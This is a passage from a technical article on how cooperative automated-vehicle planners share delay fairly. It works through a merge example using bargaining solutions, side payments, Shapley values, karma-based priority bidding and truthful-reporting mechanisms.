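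Equal weights therefore don't produce equal shares, or even an acceptable share for each vehicle. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026), on fleets of automated vehicles, likewise notes that minimising total travel time "places no constraint on who absorbs the delay". The total is the same whether ten cars lose three seconds each or one car loses thirty and the others lose nothing. A planner that is meant to treat these cases differently needs a rule for sharing the delay.

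### Three rules applied to the merge

Let $g_i$ be the gain of vehicle *i* over the reference point, which is again the outcome in which both cars hesitate. Individual rationality admits only plans with

$$g_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every vehicle } i$$

This rules out plan A, so a planner that maximises the total gain chooses plan B. The condition sets a minimum gain for each vehicle but doesn't determine how any gain above that minimum is shared. If there were a plan with gains of 0 and 9, the planner would choose it over B.

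The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, does take the division into account. Among the plans that pass the condition, it maximises the product of the gains:

$$\max \prod_i g_i$$

The max-min rule instead maximises the smallest gain:

$$\max \min_i g_i$$

| | Main-lane car | Merging car | Total | Smallest gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: main-lane car brakes | −1 | +11 | 10 | −1 | not allowed |
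| Plan B: main-lane car changes lane | +2 | +6 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Plan C: main-lane car speeds up | +3 | +3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Nash bargaining leads to plan B and the max-min rule to plan C. Plan B's total utility is 2 seconds lower than plan A's, and plan C's is 4 seconds lower.

Multiplying the gains amounts to comparing them in percentages. A switch from C to B cuts the main-lane car's gain by a third but doubles the merging car's, so the product rises. The size of each car's unit therefore doesn't matter. If every second is worth twice as much to the main-lane driver, all the products double and B's is still the largest. The max-min rule does depend on the units. With the main-lane car's gains doubled, the smallest gain is 4 under plan B and 3 under plan C, so the planner switches from C to B. Two manufacturers that can't agree on what a unit of gain means could still use the Nash product,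 provided they agree on the reference point.

*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives the usual condition for the Nash solution to exist and be unique: the set of possible outcomes must be closed and convex, which means roughly that it has no gaps. Three separate plans don't satisfy this. For example, a plan with gains of 2 and 6 would tie with one with gains of 3 and 4, because both products are 12. Allowing lotteries between plans fills the gaps. A coin toss between those two plans gives average gains of 2.5 and 5, with a product of 12.5. In the merge, lotteries make no difference, because no mixture of A, B and C has a higher product than B alone.

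Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, compared such rules, including lotteries, in simulation. Two agents travel through a network to different destinations and save time if they pass certain points together, though one may have to wait for the other. Shedlezki and Agmon consider only joint plans in which neither agent takes longer than it would alone and neither could gain by deviating. They then choose among these plans by total time saved, the Nash product, the max-min rule, or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which compares each agent's gain with the most it could have obtained. In the merge, plan B gives the main-lane car two-thirds of its best allowed gain and the merging car its full best allowed gain. Plan C gives the merging car only half, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also favours B.

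As expected, the max-min rule gave the highest total travel times and the utilitarian rule the lowest, but each agent's own travel time was nearly the same under all the rules. Requiring plans to be stable, so that neither agent could gain by deviating, made a clearer difference. The more time the agents could save by cooperating, the further the stable plans fell short of the best joint plan. The choice of rule may matter more in a merge, because the two cars compete for the same place, while the agents in this network save time at the same points.

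Other rules directly limit the difference between vehicles. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026), on finding conflict-free paths for many agents, includes envy-freeness up to a tolerance ε. If envy is measured as the difference in seconds gained, the main-lane driver envies the merging driver by 12 under plan A, by 4 under B and not at all under C, so a tolerance of 4 would allow plan B.

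### What a payment changes

All these rules assume that the seconds stay where the plan puts them. If the merging car can transfer something worth *t* seconds to the main-lane car, plan A gives them

$$g_{\text{main}} = -1 + t, \qquad g_{\text{merge}} = 11 - t$$

Neither car loses as long as *t* is between 1 and 11, and both do better than under plan B if *t* is strictly between 3 and 5. At *t* = 4.5, the main-lane car gains 3.5 seconds, more than it would from any plan without a payment, and the merging car gains 6.5. The total gain stays at 10 seconds, so the cars no longer have to give up two seconds of it to protect the main-lane driver.

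The cars still have to agree on the size of the payment. If they would otherwise hesitate, both the Nash product and the max-min rule lead to a payment of 6, which leaves each car with a gain of 5. But the merging car would refuse to pay 6 if it could have plan B without paying, since B gives it a gain of 6. With B as the fallback, the payment adds only two seconds to the total gain. Splitting these equally means a payment of 4, which leaves the merging car with a gain of 7 and the other car with a gain of 3.

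The cars also have to agree on the payment before they move, because a merging car no longer has a reason to pay once it is in the gap. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) assumes that players can sign binding contracts before the game starts.

Lin, Li and Jabari (2019), in *Pay to change lanes*, applied the idea to lane changes on a busy road. They objected that earlier cooperative planners produced winners and losers by maximising the group's utility. In their scheme, the cars also choose the plan with the highest total utility, measured in money, but one car then pays the other to share it. In one example, changing lane would save a car 2.26 seconds, and its driver values time at 10 dollars an hour. Not giving way would save the car behind the gap 0.34 seconds, and its driver values time at 25 dollars an hour. The lane change is worth 0.62 cents to the first driver, and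 keeping the gap closed is worth 0.23 cents to the second, so the first car changes lane and pays the other 0.31 cents.

The price is half of 0.62 because the model assumes that, without a deal, one car would change lane, the other would refuse to give way, and they would crash. A crash is equally bad for both, so neither has the stronger position. No crash occurs in the model, because the cars always reach an agreement. If the model instead assumed that the car behind would keep its place without a deal, that car would start out 0.23 cents ahead, and splitting the remaining gain equally would raise the price to about 0.43 cents. A driver with the right of way could reasonably insist on the higher price.

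For drivers who don't want to pay or be paid, Lin and colleagues use the Nash product, which here leads to a coin toss over who goes first. The odds would be the same if the lane change saved twenty seconds instead of two. The drawback of a rule that ignores units is that it also ignores how much more one car has at stake.

### Dividing the gain among three vehicles

With more than two vehicles, even an equal split can be unacceptable, because some vehicles contribute more than others. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives each vehicle its average contribution. Imagine the vehicles joining the plan one at a time, note how much each raises the total gain when it joins, and average over all possible orders. In symbols,

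$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* vehicles and *v(S)* is the total gain that a group *S* can achieve without the others.

Suppose a third car, in the left lane, can drop back slightly to let the main-lane car change lanes more comfortably. The main-lane car then gains 3 seconds, the merging car gains 11 and the left-lane car loses 1, for a total gain of 13 seconds. Without the left-lane car, the other two can gain a total of 10 seconds with plan A. Any group missing the main-lane car or the merging car gains nothing.

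| Order of joining | Main-lane car adds | Merging car adds | Left-lane car adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, merging, left | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Main, left, merging | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Merging, main, left | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Merging, left, main | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, main, merging | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Left, merging, main | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 1 |

These shares depend on payments because no available plan divides the seconds this way. The merging car pays the main-lane car 3 seconds' worth and the left-lane car 2. An equal split would give each car 4⅓ seconds, so the main-lane and merging cars would have 8⅔ between them, although they could get 10 by leaving out the left-lane car and get 12 under the Shapley value.

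*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, called an adaptive potential game, for coordinating automated cars that share a junction with human drivers. The framework calculates a Shapley value for each vehicle and uses it as a weight in the sum that the planner maximises, not to give the vehicle a share of a benefit. A vehicle in the middle of the junction tends to get a high weight because it affects the others most, and its weight falls towards zero as it leaves. The weights are deliberately unequal and favour vehicles that could cause a collision or a deadlock, not vehicles that have made a sacrifice.

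"Potential game" describes how the system utility is built. Each vehicle's utility has one part that depends only on its own action, such as progress and comfort, and one part for each other vehicle, which measures the time gap between their arrivals at the point where their paths cross. The system utility includes each vehicle's own part and counts each pair once. Before the weights are applied, if one vehicle alone changes its action, its own utility and the system utility change by the same amount. The best plan for the system is therefore also one in which no vehicle can increase its own utility by changing only its own action.

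Fang and colleagues present this as optimising individual and system objectives at the same time. That is partly a result of how the system objective is defined. A plain sum of the vehicles' utilities would count every pair twice, and a different plan could have the highest total. The method also does not guarantee that every vehicle gains, since plan A can be an equilibrium too.

In simulations of a junction without traffic lights, Fang and colleagues counted a run as successful if no vehicles collided and all of them got through within 40 seconds. The success rate rose from 93 per cent when 37.5 per cent of the vehicles were automated to 99 per cent when all were. Switching off the Shapley update lowered the success rate by 5.2 percentage points on average, and switching off the part that learns each human driver's preferences lowered it by about 4. With 100 runs per setting, most of the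 individual differences could be chance, but a drop from 97 to 86 per cent at one setting probably isn't, and the differences were in the same direction at all six settings. The full method had collisions in 1 per cent of runs at the two lowest shares of automated vehicles and none at higher shares, while six other methods had collision rates of up to 23 per cent. The average delay when all vehicles were automated was 7.6 seconds.

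A field test combined real cars with simulated human-driven ones. In a simpler scene with three real vehicles, a start-up's planner left two automated cars stuck until their safety drivers took over, at about 24 and 35 seconds. The new planner got every vehicle through a scene with three simulated cars added. This is encouraging, but each planner had only one run. The results cover collisions, completion and average delay, so they support using the Shapley value to find the vehicles that matter most to the plan, but don't show that it divides the delay fairly.

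### Fairness rules at simulated junctions

Two recent planners for junctions without traffic lights include a fairness rule. One is by Ghori and colleagues, who measure fairness by comparing crossing order with arrival order. Their controller penalises changes to that order. In the densest traffic, with control starting 80 metres from the junction, the penalty cut the number of vehicles crossing out of order from 572 to 261. Total delay rose by about 8 per cent, from 305 to 328 seconds, which is less than a tenth of a second for each out-of-order crossing avoided. In the lightest traffic, delay rose by about 5 per cent. The controller could start 40 metres from the junction without the penalty, but needed about 60 metres with it.

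Shi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fair and Safe*, borrowed a formula for inequity aversion from behavioural economics. In their simulated junction, one vehicle at a time has the right to drive its planned path, and a central module keeps reassigning this right to the vehicle with the highest score:

$$p_i - \frac{\beta_1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(p_j - p_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_2}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(p_i - p_j, 0) + \delta v_i$$

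Here *N* is the number of vehicles, and $p_i$ combines how long a vehicle has waited, how long ago it last had the right, and how often it has had the right recently. The next two terms penalise being behind the others (typical weight 1.5) and being ahead of them (typical weight 0.5). The last term is a bonus for vehicles whose speed differs from the average.

As long as β₂ is below 1, the inequity terms do not change the order of the vehicles' scores before the speed bonus is added, because a higher *p* always means a higher score. This is true for any number of vehicles. For example, two vehicles with *p* values of 1 and 0.4 score 0.7 and −0.5 before the bonus. The terms change only how far apart the scores are, and therefore how easily the speed bonus can reverse the order. Most of the fairness must therefore come from counting waiting time and from a rule that passes over vehicles which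 have recently held the right at least half the time.

Shi and colleagues measured fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 if all vehicles have held the right equally often and 1/*N* if one vehicle has had every turn. In heavy traffic, the index was about 0.95, compared with 0.84 for a junction with stop signs on every arm. When most of the heavy traffic came from a few directions, 3,480 vehicles an hour got through, compared with 1,440 with stop signs. Fairness and efficiency improved together, but stop signs are an easy baseline to beat. The simulated cars could also accelerate and brake at up to 15 m/s², about one and a half times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. Real cars would need longer gaps, so fewer would get through.

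### Vetoes, the worst-placed vehicle and safety

Individual rationality lets any vehicle veto a plan that makes it worse off, so a small loss to one vehicle can block a large gain to another. Whether this happens in the merge depends on the reference point. Suppose the main-lane car would otherwise keep its speed while the merging car waits 12 seconds. With the delays assumed for the Gini calculation, plans A, B and C delay the main-lane car by 5, 2 and 1 seconds and save the merging car 11, 6 and 3 seconds. All three plans reduce the total delay, but individual rationality rules them out because the main-lane car loses time. Compensating that car with a payment would solve this. Without payments, the planner could tolerate small losses. A limit of two seconds, for instance, would allow plan B.

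*A Framework for Self-Enforced Optimal Interaction Between Connected Vehicles*, by Stryszowski, Longo and colleagues, uses both a payment and a form of veto. When a fast car catches up with a slower one, it can pay the slower car to speed up so that they drive on together. The cars look for the speed with the lowest combined cost, but the slower car's extra cost, before the payment, must not exceed the faster car's. Suppose the drivers prefer 100 and 130 km/h, cost grows with the square of the deviation, and the same deviation costs the faster driver three times as much. The combined cost is lowest at 122.5 km/h, but the limit keeps the cars to about 119 km/h, which raises the combined cost by 7 per cent. The limit gives the slower driver little protection, since the payment already covers that driver's whole extra cost.

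Negotiators can also use a veto to hold out for more. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles, with 135 trials for each combination of aims. They reached agreement in 32 per cent of trials when both sides were aggressive and in 99 per cent when both aimed for fairness. The rate was 84 per cent when only the automated side aimed for fairness and 55 per cent when only the human-driven side did. Agreement did not guarantee a good plan, since 36 of the 134 agreements reached when both sides aimed for fairness failed the paper's criterion for utilisation.

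The max-min rule has the opposite weakness, because it can sacrifice almost any gain to help the worst-placed vehicle slightly. If a fourth plan saved the main-lane car 2.9 seconds and the merging car 60, the rule would still select plan C, which saves each car 3 seconds, so the merging car would lose 57 seconds for the main-lane car to gain a tenth of a second. The Nash product would favour the fourth plan by 174 to 9.

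The choice of plan also depends on whether "worst-placed" refers to gains or to delays. Plan C has the highest minimum gain, so a planner that protects the driver with the smallest gain would let the main-lane car speed up. Plan A has the shortest maximum delay, so a planner that protects the driver with the longest delay would make that car brake. If a third car neither gains nor loses under any plan, every Nash product is zero and no plan can raise the smallest gain above zero, so the planner has to leave such cars out before it applies either rule.

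A planner has to apply safety limits before any of these rules. If a plan gave both cars 4 seconds by leaving half the usual gap between them, it would beat plan C under the max-min rule and plan B under the Nash product, unless the planner had already rejected it as unsafe. Lin and colleagues keep safety out of their payments because they hold that safety cannot and should not be traded. Ghori and colleagues require at least 3 metres between vehicles in the same stream, regardless of how this affects the crossing order.

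Shi and colleagues warn that an algorithm which spreads delay evenly could reduce safe distances or reaction times. In their design, a separate filter corrects the steering and acceleration of whichever vehicle has the right to go. The filter's safety condition is not an absolute limit, because it includes some slack so that the filter always finds a solution. Their simulations had no collisions, but in medium and heavy traffic, vehicles came critically close more often than with stop signs.

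## Fairness over repeated encounters: reciprocity and credits

A driver who loses a second by giving way in one merge may save eleven in the next, when somebody else gives way. Suppose a vehicle gives way in a share *p* of its encounters and loses *L* seconds each time, while in the rest it gains *G*. Its average gain per encounter is

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L$$

which is positive only if *p* is below G/(G + L). In plan A of the running example, where the main-lane car brakes for the merging car, the loss is 1 and the gain is 11. A driver then comes out ahead as long as they give way in fewer than 11 of every 12 encounters. With a loss of 4 and a gain of 5, the limit is 5/9, so a driver who gives way only slightly more often than not already loses. Both plans raise total utility, so both count as rational cooperation.

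| Share of encounters in which the driver gives way | Average gain with loss 1, gain 11 | Average gain with loss 4, gain 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | +8 | +2.75 |
| 1/2 | +5 | +0.5 |
| 3/4 | +2 | −1.75 |
| 19/20 | −0.4 | −3.55 |

A driver can come out ahead without getting an equal share. In the middle column, a driver who gives way three times out of four still gains, but only a quarter as much as one who gives way once in four.

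The sizes of the loss and gain also determine how long drivers have to wait for their gains to outweigh their losses. If a coin toss decides the roles in each encounter, a driver who loses 4 in one role and gains 5 in the other has about a 38 per cent chance of a net loss after ten encounters. With a loss of 1 and a gain of 11, the chance is one in 1,024.

Knies's simulations of German motorway traffic give a rough idea of realistic gains and losses. With central planning, the vehicle that helped lost 0.14 points on average and the other three gained 0.27 each. If gains and losses always had these sizes, a vehicle would gain overall as long as it helped in fewer than about 66 per cent of its encounters. This limit is much stricter than 11/12 because the three other vehicles share the gain from one vehicle's help.

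### Why roles may not alternate

At slip roads, location determines the roles, so a commuter's route largely determines who helps whom. Vehicle type also matters. Mertens and colleagues describe a truck that pulls out to overtake another truck while a car approaches quickly from behind. The car has to slow down, and German law allows the truck up to 45 seconds to finish. A driver who wants to travel at 130 km/h but has to follow at 85 km/h for all 45 seconds loses about 16 seconds. That driver will rarely need the same favour from a truck. Letting a slow truck in at a slip road can also delay a car by more than the initial braking does, since the car may remain stuck behind the truck.

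Software can also cause the same car to make the sacrifice every time, even when two cars take equal turns on the main lane. In the running example, a main-lane car with a cooperation factor of 0.7 chooses plan A, while one with a factor of 0.2 speeds up and chooses plan C. Suppose two such cars meet repeatedly, swapping lanes each time, and the merging car always goes along with the other's choice. Compared with both hesitating, the more cooperative car loses 1 second on the main lane and gains 3 when merging, an average gain of 1 second per encounter. The other car gains 3 seconds on the main lane and 11 when merging, an average of 7.

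Vehicles can sometimes alternate deliberately. Trucks in a platoon follow each other closely to reduce air resistance, but Mertens and colleagues note that the leading truck saves much less fuel than the others. Because the trucks stay together for hours, they could take turns at the front, which two strangers meeting at a slip road cannot do.

### Free riders

To see what a free rider gains by never granting cooperation, suppose cars meet in pairs and a coin toss decides which one is on the main lane. Cooperators brake for the merging car, as in plan A, while free riders keep their speed and make it wait. Counted from that outcome, the average gains in seconds per encounter are:

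| Free riders among the other cars | Cooperator | Free rider |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 5.5 |
| Half | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Almost all | −0.5 | 0 |

A free rider always does half a second better than a cooperator, however many other free riders there are. But if everyone free rides, each driver forgoes the 5 seconds they would gain if everyone cooperated. With a loss of 4 seconds and a gain of 5, the free rider's advantage grows to 2 seconds and the benefit of universal cooperation shrinks to half a second.

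Mertens and colleagues argue that free riders can exploit a cooperative environment when nobody tracks how trustworthy and fair its members are. Human drivers are less likely to help someone they don't trust, but they seldom recognise a stranger's car.

In game theory, the standard way to sustain cooperation is to punish anyone who deviates. Folk theorems, reviewed in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022), show that this can work when players care enough about the future. Even in a large population of strangers, a visible mark of each player's good or bad standing can be enough to sustain cooperation.

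Suppose a driver who refuses to brake gets a bad mark and nobody ever gives way to them again. Each future encounter counts α times as much as the one before. Refusing saves one second now but forfeits an average of 5 seconds in every later encounter, so braking is worthwhile if

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot 5 > 1$$

which holds whenever α is above 1/6. With a loss of 4 and a gain of 5, α has to be above 8/9. For a driver who is always on the main lane, no α is high enough, because the punishment takes nothing away from them.

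Marks work only if others can tell when someone deserves one. A driver who refuses to brake may be selfish or may be rushing to a hospital. Elokda and colleagues point out that the desired behaviour is for drivers to report their urgency truthfully, and it isn't obvious how anyone would detect a lie.

### The cooperative reward system of 2015

Patrick Pascheka and Michael Düring, who had defined cooperation by total utility, soon addressed the problem of fixed roles. They presented an extension in a 2015 conference paper, *Advanced Cooperative Decentralized Decision Making using a Cooperative Reward System*. Kurzer and colleagues say such extensions aim to prevent cooperation from becoming "single sided".

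Franke and colleagues explain that "acquired priority" implements the reward system by giving a vehicle's costs extra weight in the sum, as can also be done for an ambulance. This priority is supposed to distribute the roles of "donor" and "taker" fairly in the long term.

Burger and colleagues cite the 2015 paper when discussing what a vehicle might receive for giving others more weight: money, travel-time credit, a reputation for trustworthiness or "memories of cost". Neither they nor Franke and colleagues give the rule for earning priority or say how quickly a vehicle uses it up.

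Suppose a main-lane car has acquired a weight *w* while the merging car still has a weight of 1. The planner then compares weighted utilities of 11 − *w* for plan A, 6 + 2*w* for plan B, in which the main-lane car changes lane, and 3 + 3*w* for plan C. It chooses A up to a weight of 5/3, B up to a weight of 3, and C beyond that. With a weight of 2, the main-lane car therefore gains 2 seconds instead of losing 1, and total utility falls by only 2 seconds.

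If plan A and hesitating were the only options, the weight would have to exceed 11 to spare the main-lane car. Acquired priority therefore helps a frequent donor first in situations where it burdens the others little. It may do nothing for a commuter whose encounters all have such uneven stakes. Franke and colleagues' alternative rule squares each weighted cost, so a weight of 2 counts as 4 and priority takes effect sooner.

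Not every later system tracks past favours. In *Method and apparatus for cooperatively coordinating future driving maneuvers of a vehicle* (Fuchs, Wildschutte and colleagues, 2022), a patent assigned to Bosch and Continental, each vehicle compares its current driving effort with the other's to determine whether it makes more sense to request help or to grant it. The patent's claims do not account for earlier sacrifices, so the result would be the same even if a car had already given way ten times that morning.

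### How karma works

Elokda and colleagues propose keeping such an account in the form of karma, points that a vehicle can use only to compete for priority. Their model covers any scarce resource that two users want at the same time, including a place in a merge. An encounter has four steps:

1. Each vehicle submits a sealed bid, which can't be higher than its balance.
2. The vehicle with the higher bid goes first. A coin toss settles ties.
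3. The winner pays its bid.
4. The payment goes either directly to the vehicle that gave way or into a common pool, which the system divides among all vehicles.

Either way, the total number of points stays the same. Vehicles can't buy points with money, which distinguishes karma from the payments for a single manoeuvre.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the common pool with three cars that start with 9 points each. The winners of similar encounters elsewhere add points to the same pool. The two cars that have just met receive 3 points each from the pool, and the example counts only their shares.

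| Encounter | Goes first | Gives way | Balances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purple, urgent, bids 6 of 9 | Blue bids 2 of 9 | Purple 6, blue 12 |
| 2 | Blue, urgent, bids 6 of 12 | Orange bids 3 of 9 | Blue 9, orange 12 |
| 3 | Orange, urgent, bids 6 of 12 | Purple bids 1 of 6 | Orange 9, purple 9 |

Each car has gone first once, when it was in a hurry, and given way once. All three are back at 9 points. If the winner gave the points directly to the other car, all three would also return to 9, but purple would drop to 3 points in between instead of 6, leaving it less to bid if another urgent trip came up.

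Now suppose blue pretends to be urgent in the first encounter and bids 7. It beats purple and has 9 − 7 + 3 = 5 points left. In the second encounter, when it is actually urgent, it bids all 5 and still beats orange. So far, exaggerating has helped blue. But it now has only the 3 points it receives from the pool, so a rival that bids 6 in the next encounter will beat it, however urgent blue's trip is. Karma limits how often a driver can overstate urgency, although it doesn't stop them from doing so once.

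A rational bidder weighs the present encounter against later ones. In Elokda and colleagues' model, a vehicle that gives way suffers a cost equal to its urgency *u*, and one that goes first suffers none. With a balance of *k*, the vehicle chooses the bid *b* that maximises

$$-u \cdot \Pr(\text{gives way} \mid b) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(u', k')\bigr]$$

where *u′* and *k′* are its urgency and balance at the next encounter, and *V* is the value of being in that position. A higher bid improves the chance of going first now but reduces the expected balance later. Points have no value of their own, so this future benefit is the only reason to save them.

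### What the equilibrium analysis found

A vehicle's best bid depends on what the others bid, so Elokda and colleagues look for a stationary Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no vehicle can do better by changing its own bidding, given the other vehicles' bids and balances, and the distribution of balances and urgencies in the population stays the same over time when all vehicles bid this way. They prove that such an equilibrium exists for any average balance, provided that the system preserves total karma and that small changes in the population do not cause sudden jumps in a vehicle's prospects. It remains open whether the equilibrium is unique and whether vehicles that learn by trial and error will reach it.

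They then calculated equilibria for a population in which trips usually have an urgency of 1 and occasionally 10, with some advance warning of an urgent trip. With an average balance of 10 points and an α of 0.98, vehicles bid sparingly, bid more when their trip was urgent, and bid nothing if they were short of points and expected an urgent trip soon.

In simulations with 200 vehicles and 1,000 encounters each, karma came close to the efficiency of an imaginary dictator who knows every vehicle's urgency and always favours the more urgent one. It also distributed priority and costs much more evenly than the dictator did.

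These results depend on how much weight vehicles give to the future, which α sets. When α is 0, every vehicle bids its whole balance. Under direct payment, one vehicle then holds all the points at a time, and coin tosses decide encounters between the others. The common pool prevents this and performed better than direct payment at every α, though the difference was small for far-sighted vehicles. Fairness deteriorated sharply when vehicles didn't discount the future at all.

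The results are for vehicles that are alike, but the formula for the best bid also applies when vehicles differ permanently. Multiplying all of a vehicle's urgencies by 11 multiplies both terms of the formula by 11, so its best bids stay the same. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by measuring its customers' costs in larger units. This avoids the problem with ETSI's cost scale, on which the car with the lower limit of effort seemed to sacrifice more.

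But the same property makes karma wasteful when roles are fixed. Suppose one driver is always on the main lane and loses 1 second by giving way, while another always joins from the slip road and loses 11 seconds by waiting. Each driver's own stakes are the same at every encounter, so neither has a reason to bid more than the other, and each should go first about half the time. Compared with the main-lane driver always giving way, that driver's average loss falls from 1 second to 0.5, but the merging driver's average gain falls from 11 seconds to 5.5, so the total gain falls from 10 seconds to 5. If the two drivers swapped roles regularly, they would save points on the main lane and spend them when merging, and the total gain would stay close to 10 seconds.

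Karma therefore works best for drivers whose needs vary. For drivers with fixed roles, it replaces one-sided cooperation with turn-taking. This is fairer, but it adds a long delay for the merging driver to save the main-lane driver very little time. Elokda and colleagues also tested populations with different values of α, and they suggest taxing balances and redistributing the proceeds to remedy some of the effects.

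*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) gives another definition of equilibrium, in which each resource has a constant price in karma that matches demand to capacity. This definition suits a priority lane that many drivers want at once better than it suits a merge between two cars.

### An experiment with 400 people

The 2022 paper mentions only one real-life example of a karma-like system, in which American food banks bid "shares" for donated food. It is widely considered a success, but food banks have staff who can plan their bids. To find out how untrained people bid, Elokda and colleagues recruited 400 participants through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into 20 groups of 20.

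Participants played 50 rounds against changing, anonymous opponents. Everyone started with a bidding balance of 9 points and could hold at most 18. In each round they learned their own urgency and had ten seconds to bid. The winner's score increased by their urgency, and higher scores earned more money. In half of the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the other half, it was usually 1 but was 9 in a quarter of cases. Some groups could bid any amount, while others could bid only nothing or half their balance.

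In 19 of the 20 groups, the total score was higher than the score expected from a coin toss. The median improvement was about 5 per cent with frequent, moderate urgency and 9 per cent with rare, high urgency. If the more urgent player had always won, the improvement would have been about 33 and 50 per cent respectively, so the median group achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Restricting the bids made no significant difference overall.

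The main mistake was bidding too much when urgency was low. The worst-performing tenth of players bid about the same whether their urgency was high or low, while the best performers bid close to the equilibrium. Players whose bids differed from the equilibrium by one point on average still got almost the full benefit. A car's software could calculate bids better than a person with ten seconds to decide, but it would still need the trip's urgency as an input.

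Elokda and colleagues call the result an "(almost) Pareto improvement" because 90 per cent of participants did better than under random allocation. They compared participants by rank, for instance the third-lowest tenth under karma with the third-lowest tenth under coin tosses, where some people are also unlucky, so the comparison does not show that each person scored more than they could have expected from coin tosses. Under karma, the typical player in the third-lowest tenth scored 2 per cent less than that expectation, and the typical player in the lowest tenth scored 52 per cent less.

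The lowest tenth were mostly people who had stopped taking part, so the system bid zero for them. Drivers who ignored a karma system might likewise end up giving way to everyone. With the dropouts excluded, the lowest tenth did about as well as under random allocation. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can benefit from karma without understanding its theory, but the players were not driving and had no right of way to give up.

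### Overstated costs

The incentive to report false costs that Ulbrich and colleagues pointed out also exists at a junction where neither of two cars has priority. Waiting would delay car X by 3 seconds and car Y by 5, so Y should go first. If X reports a delay of 6 seconds, the planner lets X go first, which delays Y by 5 seconds to save X 3, and records the decision as efficient. Y will learn to exaggerate too. As Elokda and colleagues point out, everyone then has an incentive to report the highest urgency every time, and the allocation becomes random.

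Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments remove this incentive by charging each vehicle for the harm its presence does to the others. If *g<sub>j</sub>(x)* is vehicle *j*'s reported gain from plan *x*, and *x*\* is the plan with the highest total, then vehicle *i* pays

$$t_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} g_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} g_j(x^*)$$

At the junction, Y goes first and pays 3, because X would not have to wait if Y were absent. X pays nothing. If X falsely claims a loss of 6, it goes first but pays 5 to avoid a loss of 3, so lying leaves it 2 seconds worse off. A vehicle's report affects which plan is chosen, but its payment under any given plan depends only on the others' reports.

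In the merge, the planner chooses plan A. If it had ignored the merging car's interests, it would have chosen C, which is 4 seconds better than A for the main-lane car. The merging car therefore pays 4 and keeps a gain of 7. The main-lane car pays nothing but still loses 1 second. If it exaggerates that loss to 4 seconds, the planner switches to B, and the main-lane car must pay 5 for a gain of 2.

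Passing the merging car's 4 seconds on to the main-lane car would bring back the incentive to lie. The main-lane car could report a loss of 2.9 seconds under plan A. Plan A would still beat plan B by 8.1 to 8, and the payment would rise from 4 to 5.9 seconds. The payment therefore has to go elsewhere. Dividing it among thousands of vehicles would largely remove that incentive, since hardly any of it would return to the cars involved, but it would leave the main-lane driver without real compensation.

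If the main-lane car has the right of way, it can refuse a deal that leaves it worse off. Suppose the only options are plan A and the main-lane car keeping its speed. A version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme that makes both honesty and participation worthwhile charges the merging car 1 second, the main-lane car's loss, and pays the main-lane car 11 seconds, the merging car's gain. Neither car can improve its own price by lying, but an outside party must supply the missing 10 seconds, which equals the manoeuvre's entire net gain.

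The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no cleverer scheme avoids this problem. Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer, here the main-lane car with its right of way and the merging car that wants it. Each knows only its own value, and each cares only about that value and the payment. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so it isn't certain in advance whether a deal is worthwhile. Under these assumptions, no scheme can do all of the following:

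- make honest reporting the best strategy when the other party is honest;
- ensure that neither party expects to lose by taking part;
- carry out every worthwhile deal and no others;
- manage without money from outside.

If the main-lane car's loss and the merging car's gain are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 seconds, the best scheme without a subsidy allows a deal only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 3 seconds. It still achieves 84 per cent of the possible benefit. Plan A, with a loss of 1 second and a gain of 11, would go ahead, but the plan with a loss of 4 and a gain of 5 would not.

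The theorem does not apply, for example, if everyone knows that the loss is never above 4 seconds and the gain never below 6. A fixed price of 5 then works, and nobody needs to report anything. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that efficient, voluntary and self-financing schemes are also possible if the parties start with sufficiently equal shares of the good. A junction without priority rules is closer to this case than a merge is, because neither car starts with the whole right to go first.

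Doing without payments is no easier in a single encounter. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Elokda and colleagues discuss, shows that with three or more options and no restrictions on preferences, any rule under which nobody can gain by lying lets one party dictate the outcome.

When drivers meet repeatedly, a planner can limit how often each one claims to be urgent. For example, if drivers are urgent half the time, each could receive 20 tokens to use over 40 encounters. The 2024 karma paper describes an earlier experiment by Engelmann and Grimm in which people using such tokens came close to the best possible result. However, the planner has to know how often drivers are urgent to set the right number of tokens. When Elokda and colleagues simulated allocations with about half or twice that number, roughly half of the possible benefit remained. Karma does not require this knowledge,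 because drivers decide how much to bid.

Karma bids depend on the driver's balance and the trips they expect to make as well as on urgency, so they are not honest reports of urgency. Elokda and colleagues argue that this does little harm as long as urgent drivers usually outbid the others, which they did in the calculated equilibria.

### Accounts, privacy and newcomers

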